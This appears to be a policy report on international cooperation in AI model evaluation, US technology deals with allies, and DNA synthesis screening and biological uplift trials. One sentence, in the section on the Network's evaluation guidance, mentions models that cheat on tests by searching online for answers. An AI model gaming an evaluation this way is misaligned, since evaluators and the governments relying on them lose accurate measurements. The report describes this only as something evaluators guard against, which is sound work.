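For the cybersecurity strand, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two sets of tasks, Cybench and the 79-task Intercode. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score but not the other's, although the report's analysis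 and its list of key findings differ on which.

The testers also found faults in the tests. They searched the records of failed Intercode attempts for signs of a broken test environment, such as a missing file or a service that didn't respond, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of it. These faults probably made some of the scores too low, though a more capable model might have found a way around them.

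The American role shrank over the three exercises. The United States helped lead the first and contributed analysis to the second. It was not among the nine participants in the third, although the testers used an American version of Cybench. The US government was rewriting its AI policy at the time.

### Separating chance from method

An invented example shows why it is hard to compare results from different institutes. Suppose that institutes A and B test the same agent on the same 50 tasks. A records 30 successes (60%) and B records 24 (48%). The gap of 12 percentage points looks large. But if we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference, which is a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

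√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 50) ≈ 0.099, or about 10 points.

The gap is 1.2 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance. Even if the agent's true success rate were the same at both institutes, a gap of 12 points or more would appear more than one time in five.

More tasks would reduce this problem. With 5,000 tasks each, the standard error would fall to about one point, and a gap due only to luck would almost disappear.

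But suppose that B's prompt was less clear than A's, and that this lowered the agent's score by 12 points. With 5,000 tasks the gap would still be about 12 points, and the institutes would now be very confident that it was real. They might conclude that the developer had given them different versions of the model. The same would happen if B left out a tool the agent needed, or if A looked only at the final result while B also failed any agent that took an unsafe step on the way. Extra tasks can't remove a difference like this, so the institutes have to use the same method, or one has to rerun the test with the other's method and see whether the gap closes.

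They can also learn more from the original 50 tasks by comparing their results one by one. If A's agent succeeded on six tasks that B's failed, and the other 44 results matched, the testers should read the records of those six tasks and look for a cause, because six disagreements would all go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time. If the results differed on 20 tasks instead, 13 in one direction and 7 in the other, the total gap would be the same but chance could easily explain it. The testers can't distinguish these two cases from the overall percentages, so they need to share detailed records.

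The real exercises had both kinds of problem. In November 2024, the British and American mathematics scores had margins of error of about half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain why Singapore's first score was so low. Chance mattered much more in the third exercise. On Intercode, one model passed some attempts and failed others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 39, so a single attempt at each task would have given a noisy score. The testers found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

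### San Diego and the change of name

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Afterwards the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the group's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became "Network Coordinator". Officially, the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

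The British and American governments described the Network's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described trust as the foundation of progress. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI had founded the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting, and that it took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI would also continue to advocate for US interests in the Network, although the United States no longer led it.

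### What the members agree on

The main product of San Diego was a list of eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set it up accordingly
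- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary good scientific practice that members probably had no objection to, but several points address problems they had run into themselves. For instance, if the three teams had agreed in advance whether to measure best or ordinary performance in November 2024, their reading scores would probably have been much closer.

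The members also published five questions they had not settled. One was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. The others were what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

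The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarised papers by three members. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with cheap tests. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as jailbreaks and datasets on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Individual members wrote these papers, so they don't show that all ten agree.

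The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is intended for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test AI models for governments and businesses, and covers tests in which software or another language model marks the answers.

The Network advises evaluators who are comparing models to always mark answers with the same criteria and the same grader. They can be more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a bad prompt reveals little about what a model can do. This rule is sensible, but it leaves some of the problem from the first exercise in place, since two institutes that each try to get the best out of a model can still get different scores if one is better at writing prompts.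 To address this, the Network advises evaluators to record every version they tried and why they changed it.

Evaluators can also fool themselves by adjusting prompts until a model does well on the same questions they plan to use for the reported score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions into three groups: a handful for early experiments, around 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, this split makes the final score less precise. If an institute had only 50 tasks and kept 20% of them for the final score, it would be reporting a result from ten. The Network says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a large test doesn't need such a big share for adjusting prompts.

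Other recommendations address models that cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online, and automated judges, which evaluators should check against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators should also record whether a model's safeguards were on and which company hosted it, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts.

The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, studies of uplift, or the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. These areas matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous, and members gave interpretation as one example in their mission statement. The Network plans to look at agents next. Its July update did not mention a fourth joint exercise.

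The guidance shows clear American influence. It builds on NIST's document about automated evaluations and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. The Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so the guidance could help developers who follow the code.

### Two readings of the new name

The change of name can be read as a retreat from safety. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), drew attention to the missing word. By then Britain and the United States had dropped it from the names of their own institutes. The six principles for risk assessment and the research agenda on synthetic content were prominent in San Francisco but don't appear in the Network's main announcements from San Diego and Seoul. The Network also treated it as an open question whether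 evaluations should be connected to a theory of harm, which a group of safety institutes probably would not have done.

The other interpretation is that the members chose to concentrate on work they could all still support. The Network had mostly worked on measurement from the start. In the pilot of November 2024, when the Network still had its old name and an American chair appointed under Biden, the testers said they were not trying to produce safety results. A narrower purpose may also have helped keep the United States involved. The country was absent from the third exercise in July 2025, but hosted the meeting in December and promoted the results in February.

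The second interpretation fits the Network's technical work better, because that changed little, but the first is more accurate about its ambitions. In 2024 the members wanted to agree on how to assess risks and interpret tests, and by 2026 they were writing guidance on how to run tests. The governments themselves still tested for dangerous capabilities. Britain and the United States published their joint cyber assessment of Kimi K3 in the same month as the Network's guidance, working as a pair rather than through the Network.

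### What the Network cannot do

The Network has no regulatory power. It can't require a company to submit a model, delay a release or fix a safeguard, and its members don't have to follow its guidance. The EU's AI Office can do some of these things, but its authority comes from European law and does not extend to the other members.

Membership does not guarantee access to models before their release. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which the Network tested, were all open-weight models, and the Network did not announce a joint test of an unreleased model in any of its three exercises. A member without its own agreement with a developer still has to wait for the public release.

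The exercises probably put little pressure on developers. The report on the second exercise named the two models but did not show which one got which score, and the report on the third did not name its models. Withholding these details may have made it easier for ten governments to publish together, but it also prevented customers from using the results to choose a safer product and outsiders from checking whether a company later fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

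## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the technology agreements with allies

Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president two months after the Network's launch. Biden's officials had hoped to develop international norms for safe AI with allies, but Trump's officials cared more about selling allies American AI and persuading them to keep advanced technology away from China. The change is clearest in two policy documents from October 2024 and July 2025.

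### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It consists of orders to American agencies, so he couldn't use it to ask allies for anything directly. But he gave the agencies several tasks that involved allies:

- The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. It had to cover relations with allies, dealings with competitors, and work in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7.
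- The Defense Department had 150 days to study whether the United States could develop and use AI jointly with "select allies and partners". The study had to suggest suitable countries and ways to test the resulting systems at the right level of secrecy.
- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to review their policies on AI, taking into account barriers to sharing models and insights with allies.
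- The National Science Foundation was to provide computing power and data to researchers who lacked them, including "trusted international collaborators".

The memorandum also covers frontier model testing at length, but Biden assigned this work only to American agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was to lead voluntary tests before release and share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developers. No foreign government was on that list, although the American and British institutes were testing models together that autumn under a separate memorandum.

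Biden wanted the international norms to match American rules as closely as possible, and the first rule he named was his October 2023 executive order on AI (number 14110). He also wanted the norms to match the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 had released that month. Trump rescinded the order after taking office in January 2025, so the main American rule that the norms were supposed to match was gone before the State Department's strategy was due on 21 February and the Defense Department's study on 23 March.

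### The international part of the Action Plan

The Trump administration published its own strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes it as a 28-page blueprint with a heavy emphasis on national security. Its last chapter, on diplomacy and security, has seven parts. The table summarises them from the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policies. All the tasks are recommendations to US agencies, but some would work only if allies cooperated.

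| Part of the chapter | Tasks for US agencies | What allies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting American AI | Collect export packages from groups of companies and help to close deals | Buy them and meet US security requirements |
| Countering Chinese influence in international bodies | Argue for the American approach to AI governance | Nothing specific |
| Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment (two parts) | Track where chips go and control more components | Nothing specific, though US officials would watch more closely in some countries |
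| Aligning protection measures | Press allies to match US controls | Adopt the controls and stop supplying adversaries |
| Evaluating frontier models | Test American and foreign models for national security risks | Nothing |
| Biosecurity | Tighten checks on orders of DNA and RNA | Adopt similar measures later |

The export packages would cover the "full stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The administration offered them to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", where joining seems to mean little more than buying the packages.

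In the plan's section on international bodies, the administration complained that too many efforts by groups such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 had promoted "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct'". It did not name the G7 code that Biden had held up as a model, though that code is an obvious candidate. It told the State and Commerce Departments to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Seven months later, NIST used the same words to explain why CAISI took part in the Network. American officials had evidently found a way to present the Network as part of the new policy, which may help explain why the United States stayed in it.

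The plan's heaviest demands on allies concern protection measures. The administration wanted allies to follow American export controls and not to "backfill", or sell an adversary goods that American companies may no longer sell it. It proposed to punish allies that backfilled with secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its trade with a third one, and with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. It also wanted allies to stop adversaries from supplying the allies' defence industries or buying controlling stakes in defence suppliers.

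This part also proposes an "AI global alliance". The State Department would lead a "technology diplomacy strategic plan" to persuade important allies to introduce export controls and "AI protection systems" that match the American ones. The administration's specific aim was to ensure that allies did not supply adversaries with technologies that the United States was trying to control. So the proposed alliance does not include joint testing of models, although the phrase "AI protection systems" is vague enough to cover some kinds of security testing.

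In the Plan's section on evaluations, the administration told CAISI to test frontier models with their developers and other US agencies. It reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This is a good argument for testing American models early and for sharing the results with allies, who will face the same adversaries, but the administration did not draw the second conclusion. It also told CAISI to compare American models with those of adversaries and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain in July 2026 fits that task well, so working with an ally can serve the Plan even where the Plan doesn't call for it.

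On biosecurity, the administration wrote that it would be "essential to work with allies and partners" to get its measures adopted abroad, but only once the American tools and rules had matured. The specific actions it recommended were all domestic.

### Agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

In 2025 the United States signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with each of three members of the Network: Britain on 18 September, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. The deals cover much more than AI. The British one includes nuclear energy and quantum computing, and the Japanese one fusion, space and mobile networks. They were also part of a wider trade policy. The White House's summary of Trump's visit to South Korea, *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (2025), starts its list of deals with Korean Air's purchase of 103 Boeing aircraft for $36.2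 billion.

Each deal has a clause on cooperation between CAISI and the ally's own institute. In the British text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments intend to advance the partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would do this in three ways:

- working towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and in standards for AI models
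- "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities"
- exchanging staff.

The Japanese clause, in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), is similar but puts more emphasis on commerce. The two governments write of "advancing and refocusing" the partnership, and want the institutes to study particular applications as well as advanced models "to drive continued AI adoption". The clause does not provide for staff exchanges. For South Korea, Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* reports plans for the institutes to work together on metrology and standards, and mentions safety standards among the broader plans for AI.

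The White House described the clauses as narrower than they are. In *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), it said that both partnerships would refocus on "metrology and standards innovation" and omitted the study of advanced models that Japan had agreed to. In *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), it also used "refocuses" for the British deal, although the signed clause on the institutes refers only to "advancing" the partnership.

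The new British clause is thin compared with what Britain and the United States promised in 2024. Their earlier memorandum included at least one joint test of a model and information sharing across all the institutes' activities. The new memorandum includes neither, although a joint test would be one way to improve understanding of advanced models. The two governments added that the new text was not meant to affect their existing agreements, so the 2024 promises presumably still stand.

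None of the three deals is legally binding. The British and Japanese texts state this directly and add that they do not commit anyone to spend money. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that neither government had promised to change its laws or policies in specific ways. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) quoted Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, who thought the deals could lead to significant collaboration with enough support but might take years to produce tangible results. Earlier in 2025, the State Department had closed the office that negotiated and oversaw thousands of international science agreements.

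The Japanese deal took effect when it was signed, but the British one "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement that Britain and the United States had reached in May 2025. By accepting this condition, Britain tied its cooperation on AI to talks about tariffs and food.

### CAISI's conflicting duties

The clauses on institutes in the technology deals are hard to reconcile with CAISI's other instructions. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to ensure American dominance of international standards. Under the later deals, CAISI is also to develop best practices with institutes whose governments write such regulations.

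If CAISI and the South Korean institute agree on a good way to measure whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, South Korea might later require every model on its market to pass a version of that test. CAISI would then have helped design a rule that it is supposed to oppose. The South Korean deal contains a similar tension, because it links the institutes but also commits the United States to work with South Korean officials to "reduce operational burdens for technology companies", in the White House's words.

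The conflict could also make partners less open. An institute that tells CAISI which tests its government might write into law gives advance notice to an agency whose job includes resisting such laws. This matters more for the EU's AI Office than for the British institute, which has no power to regulate.

Measurement science is probably the easiest subject for CAISI to work on with allies, because two governments can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on how much of it to allow. But regulators can also use good measurements. The Network's guidance on automated tests, which CAISI helped shape, may already help developers follow the EU's code of practice.

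### The pause in the British deal

The United States suspended the British deal in December 2025, three months after signing it. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported that British officials had confirmed the pause. According to the New York Times, American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, its restrictions on food imports, and its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology companies. The reported complaints did not include model testing.

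Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. His wording was close to the condition Britain had signed. British officials said the Americans had pushed for concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Both accounts can be true, because the technology deal Britain had accepted depended on progress in those areas.

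Work on the US-UK technology deal restarted tentatively in February 2026, though apparently not on AI. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* said officials had begun discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same Financial Times report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, added that the parts on AI and quantum computing were not moving forward.

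The two governments had also planned a working group of ministers that would oversee the deal and meet within six months of its taking effect. When an MP asked about the group, the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 22 April that discussions with Washington included "future governance and delivery timelines". In his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), he did not name any members or give a date for a first meeting.

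The underlying dispute continued through the year. In August Britain signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). By then the Trump administration was threatening tariffs of 100%, which probably influenced British ministers more than the paused technology deal did. In late October, Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the deal's revival "remains partial" and that the two sides were still deadlocked over the tax and online safety.

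The pause does not seem to have stopped the institutes from working together. Microsoft announced its agreements with both of them in May 2026, and the institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July. Their partnership may have been protected because it began before the deal, under a memorandum that did not depend on trade.

### Progress with Japan and South Korea

The public record of the other two deals is short. South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out theirs, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). The group will cover AI, biotechnology, research security and several other fields. This is modest progress for four months, but Britain and the United States had made less progress on their deal.

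The clearest example of work under the deal with Japan is cooperation on making supply chains for biotechnology and medicines more resilient, which has little to do with testing AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) credited the deal with this cooperation in March 2026.

Both countries' institutes already worked with the American one through the Network, so if CAISI later does more with either of them, it may be hard to tell whether the deal made a difference.

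### The administration's case

Kratsios summarized the administration's position when he signed the deal with Japan in Tokyo. "We reject global governance of AI innovation," he said, and he presented bilateral agreements as the alternative.

The administration believes that other countries will adopt AI whoever supplies it. If American companies don't meet the demand, it argues, these countries will come to depend on America's rivals. The supplier also gains influence over how the technology works and what counts as normal practice. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards," according to *AI Action Plan*, a government website about the strategy. On this view, selling AI to allies does more for their security than negotiating a code of conduct with them, particularly in bodies where China has a say. The administration claimed that Chinese companies had already tried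 to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Some of this is persuasive. Large international bodies are slow, and their texts are often vague because so many governments have to agree to them. Smaller groups can be more practical. Britain and the United States published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, which ten governments would have struggled to do together.

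The claim about standards is less convincing for safety. Widespread use may well settle technical questions, such as how software connects to a model, but not which risks a government will accept. American models are widely used in Europe, yet the European Union has given itself the power to restrict them. Buying access to a model also does not show a country whether the model could help someone make a weapon. That requires testing, and the administration's export plan does not include a role for allies in it.

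### The critics' case

The main criticism of the deals is that the United States offered its allies products and kept the decisions for itself. ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* argued that the Americans came out ahead in the British deal, although British businesses would also benefit significantly. Much of the attention went to the £31 billion that companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Google promised to invest, mostly in AI infrastructure. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, warned that relying on large American cloud companies for computing power would make it hard for Britain to switch suppliers and could weaken its control over its data. He also thought the suspension had exposed the fragility of Britain's attempt to attract American investment while keeping its freedom to regulate.

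The signed texts contain commitments on both sides. Britain and the United States promised to promote each other's AI exports. Japan and the United States agreed to try to harmonise their AI guidelines, which gives Japan at least a chance to influence American practice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea* notes that South Korea and the United States will explore joint export deals "across Asia and beyond". How much a country gains from these promises depends on what it has to sell. Japan and South Korea have large technology industries, while Britain has no major AI developer of its own.

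The critics have a stronger case on the suspension. Washington held back a science agreement to get concessions on tax and food, and Britain had no comparable leverage. Scientists planning joint research could not know whether it would survive the next trade dispute. An ally that wants lasting cooperation on testing would therefore do better to put it in a separate agreement, as Britain had done in 2024. Even so, a separate agreement would not protect that cooperation if Washington restricted access to the models.

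## Biosecurity: screening DNA orders and testing models for biological risk

Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, but both told officials to tighten synthesis screening, the checks on orders placed with companies that sell DNA. Screening is one of two biological safeguards that allies could align. The other is testing AI models for uplift, which here means the extra help a model gives someone trying to produce a pathogen.

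Model tests cover the information a model can provide, and screening applies later, when someone orders physical genetic material. A developer can respond to a bad test result by training the model to refuse or by limiting who may use it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) treats synthesis as the key place to intercept misuse because that is where a digital sequence becomes genetic material. Screening also becomes more important as open-weight models improve. Nobody can recall a model like Kimi K3 once its weights are public, but a DNA company can still refuse an order, whatever model the customer used, if any.

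### A trial with novices

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in 2025 and published in February 2026. Active Site gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory and let some of them use AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

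These percentages represent very few people. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people finished in the AI group and five in the other. The researchers also estimated the effect on a single task, for which they had more successes to analyze. AI seemed to make success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered a novice's chances by about a quarter, or more than doubled them.

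The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no uplift. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, about ten people would have finished instead of five, a gap that chance could fairly easily produce in a trial of this size. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 630 people, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

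SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, this suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and can't easily write down, was not the only reason for the low scores. Sceptics have long argued that biology depends on this kind of knowledge. If its absence were the only barrier, better models might not help novices much, but a more accurate model would presumably remove the part of the problem caused by wrong advice.

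No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, and the indirect evidence is harder to interpret. Mehta and Hopkins write that AI now touches nearly every step in the development of a biological weapon, from the first idea to dispersal. Their claim is about where AI could be used and doesn't establish how much difference it makes at each step. The joint American and British tests of 2024 relied on questions about laboratory work, which can't establish this either.

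Governments will probably always get trial results after developers have released stronger models, because a laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse. Allies could reduce the delay and the uncertainty by running the same trial in several countries at once and pooling the results. If four institutes each recruited about 160 people, they would have enough participants to detect a doubling. A joint trial would be more useful than another set of multiple-choice questions, but far more expensive.

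### How a company checks an order

Customers order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence as text. Before manufacturing it, companies that screen orders verify who the customer is and use software to compare the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this procedure from the point of view of an executive at a DNA company and admits that it is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

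Human review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders, and companies have tried to do without it. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed to rely on an automated comparison with a list of concerning sequences that they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper than having experts interpret the matches. Critics said it would be less effective than what many companies were already doing, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this episode and explains that screening now takes up a growing share of what a company spends on each order, because the price of DNA has fallen steadily but the cost of experts has not.

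Deciding what belongs on the list is also difficult. The simplest option is to include the pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. A broader option is to include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, wherever it comes from. The broader definition works better for sequences designed with the help of AI, which can have no close relative in nature, but it is harder to apply. When American officials proposed it in 2022, several commenters found it ambiguous. Many wanted the government to maintain one central database, although some warned that a public database could be dangerous.

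Two free tools address parts of this problem. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, encrypts both the customer's order and the database before comparing them, so the customer's designs stay confidential and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The other tool is the Common Mechanism, open-source software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS is based in Switzerland, partly so that countries won't see its software as belonging to any one government. That could matter to countries that don't want to adopt an American system or can't afford to develop their own.

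### American rules, 2006 to 2026

American officials took about 18 years to set any condition requiring that DNA orders be screened. In June 2006 a Guardian journalist used an invented company's name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and international coordination. It also wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that complied. The Department of Health and Human Services instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and a much broader version in October 2023.

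The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set the funding condition in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which Biden's executive order on AI had required. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, providers were to compare orders with lists of regulated agents and check the legitimacy of customers whose orders matched. From 13 October 2026, they were also to screen shorter sequences and check for sequences known to contribute to harm, even if no regulation covered them. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, were to build screening into their products.

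Trump's withdrawal of Biden's AI order put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He wanted to strengthen enforcement and cover research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens.

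The administration's July 2025 Action Plan made similar proposals. It would require every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. The plan also proposed a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* took the plan as a sign that the White House regarded screening as a critical safeguard in the age of AI.

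The 90 days ended in August 2025 without a new framework, and companies remained unsure of the rules for more than a year afterward. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Trump's order had canceled the funding requirements. Yet in early October, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, was still warning companies that the second stage would begin on October 13 and that the government had not issued the promised guidance for it. Two informed readers could evidently disagree about whether the United States had a binding rule, so it was not in a strong position to ask allies to follow it.

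The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main terms of the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which takes full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
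- Suppliers must run orders above a minimum length through screening software that NIST has verified. They also have to confirm who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and hold on to their records for eight years or more.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, write the standards, and test suppliers and software by playing the part of an attacker.

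An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to a Chinese summary, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). He was less sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time, and the government has made NIST's duties subject to available funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought some important wording was still vague.

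The larger limitation is that the policy binds only those who take federal money, although Trump's order of May 2025 aimed to cover private research too. Officials are supposed to "encourage" its use for all orders but have no means of enforcing this. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders (the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the bill). The House has a similar bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the announcement). Neither bill had passed by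 mid-November.

Companies rarely ask for regulation, and those asking for DNA screening rules have partly commercial reasons. DNA companies that already pay for screening want their competitors to pay for it too. AI developers benefit when someone else is responsible for stopping a model's answer from being turned into a physical pathogen. These interests help explain why screening has broader support than, for example, compulsory tests of AI models, though they don't make the argument for screening wrong.

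### Rules in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

Britain published voluntary screening guidance on 8 October 2024. It covers customers, sequences, benchtop machines and what to do about doubtful orders. Mehta and Hopkins consider it similar to the 2023 American guidance.

The European Commission proposed a much stronger law in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen, whoever its customers are. Companies would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit companies according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. In an October 2026 article, Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand also has a bill that would make screening compulsory, but disputes over its provisions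 on genetically modified organisms have stalled it.

The closest thing to a common rule is ISO 20688-2:2024, from the International Organization for Standardization. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. The standard covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes. Companies anywhere can adopt it, but no government has to require it.

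| Rule | Who must comply | What it covers | Enforcement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, through their suppliers | Regulated agents first, other harmful sequences later; customers; benchtop machines | Condition of funding, with suppliers vouching for themselves | Replaced in November |
| US national policy, 2026 | The same group | Orders checked with NIST-verified software; customers; benchtop machines | Loss of funding, exclusion for up to five years, fraud law | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
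| US Senate bill | All gene synthesis providers | Orders and customers | Binding rules from the Commerce Department | Not passed |
| British guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Orders, customers, benchtop machines | None | In use |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell in the EU | Orders, suspicious transactions, benchtop machines | Audits and fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
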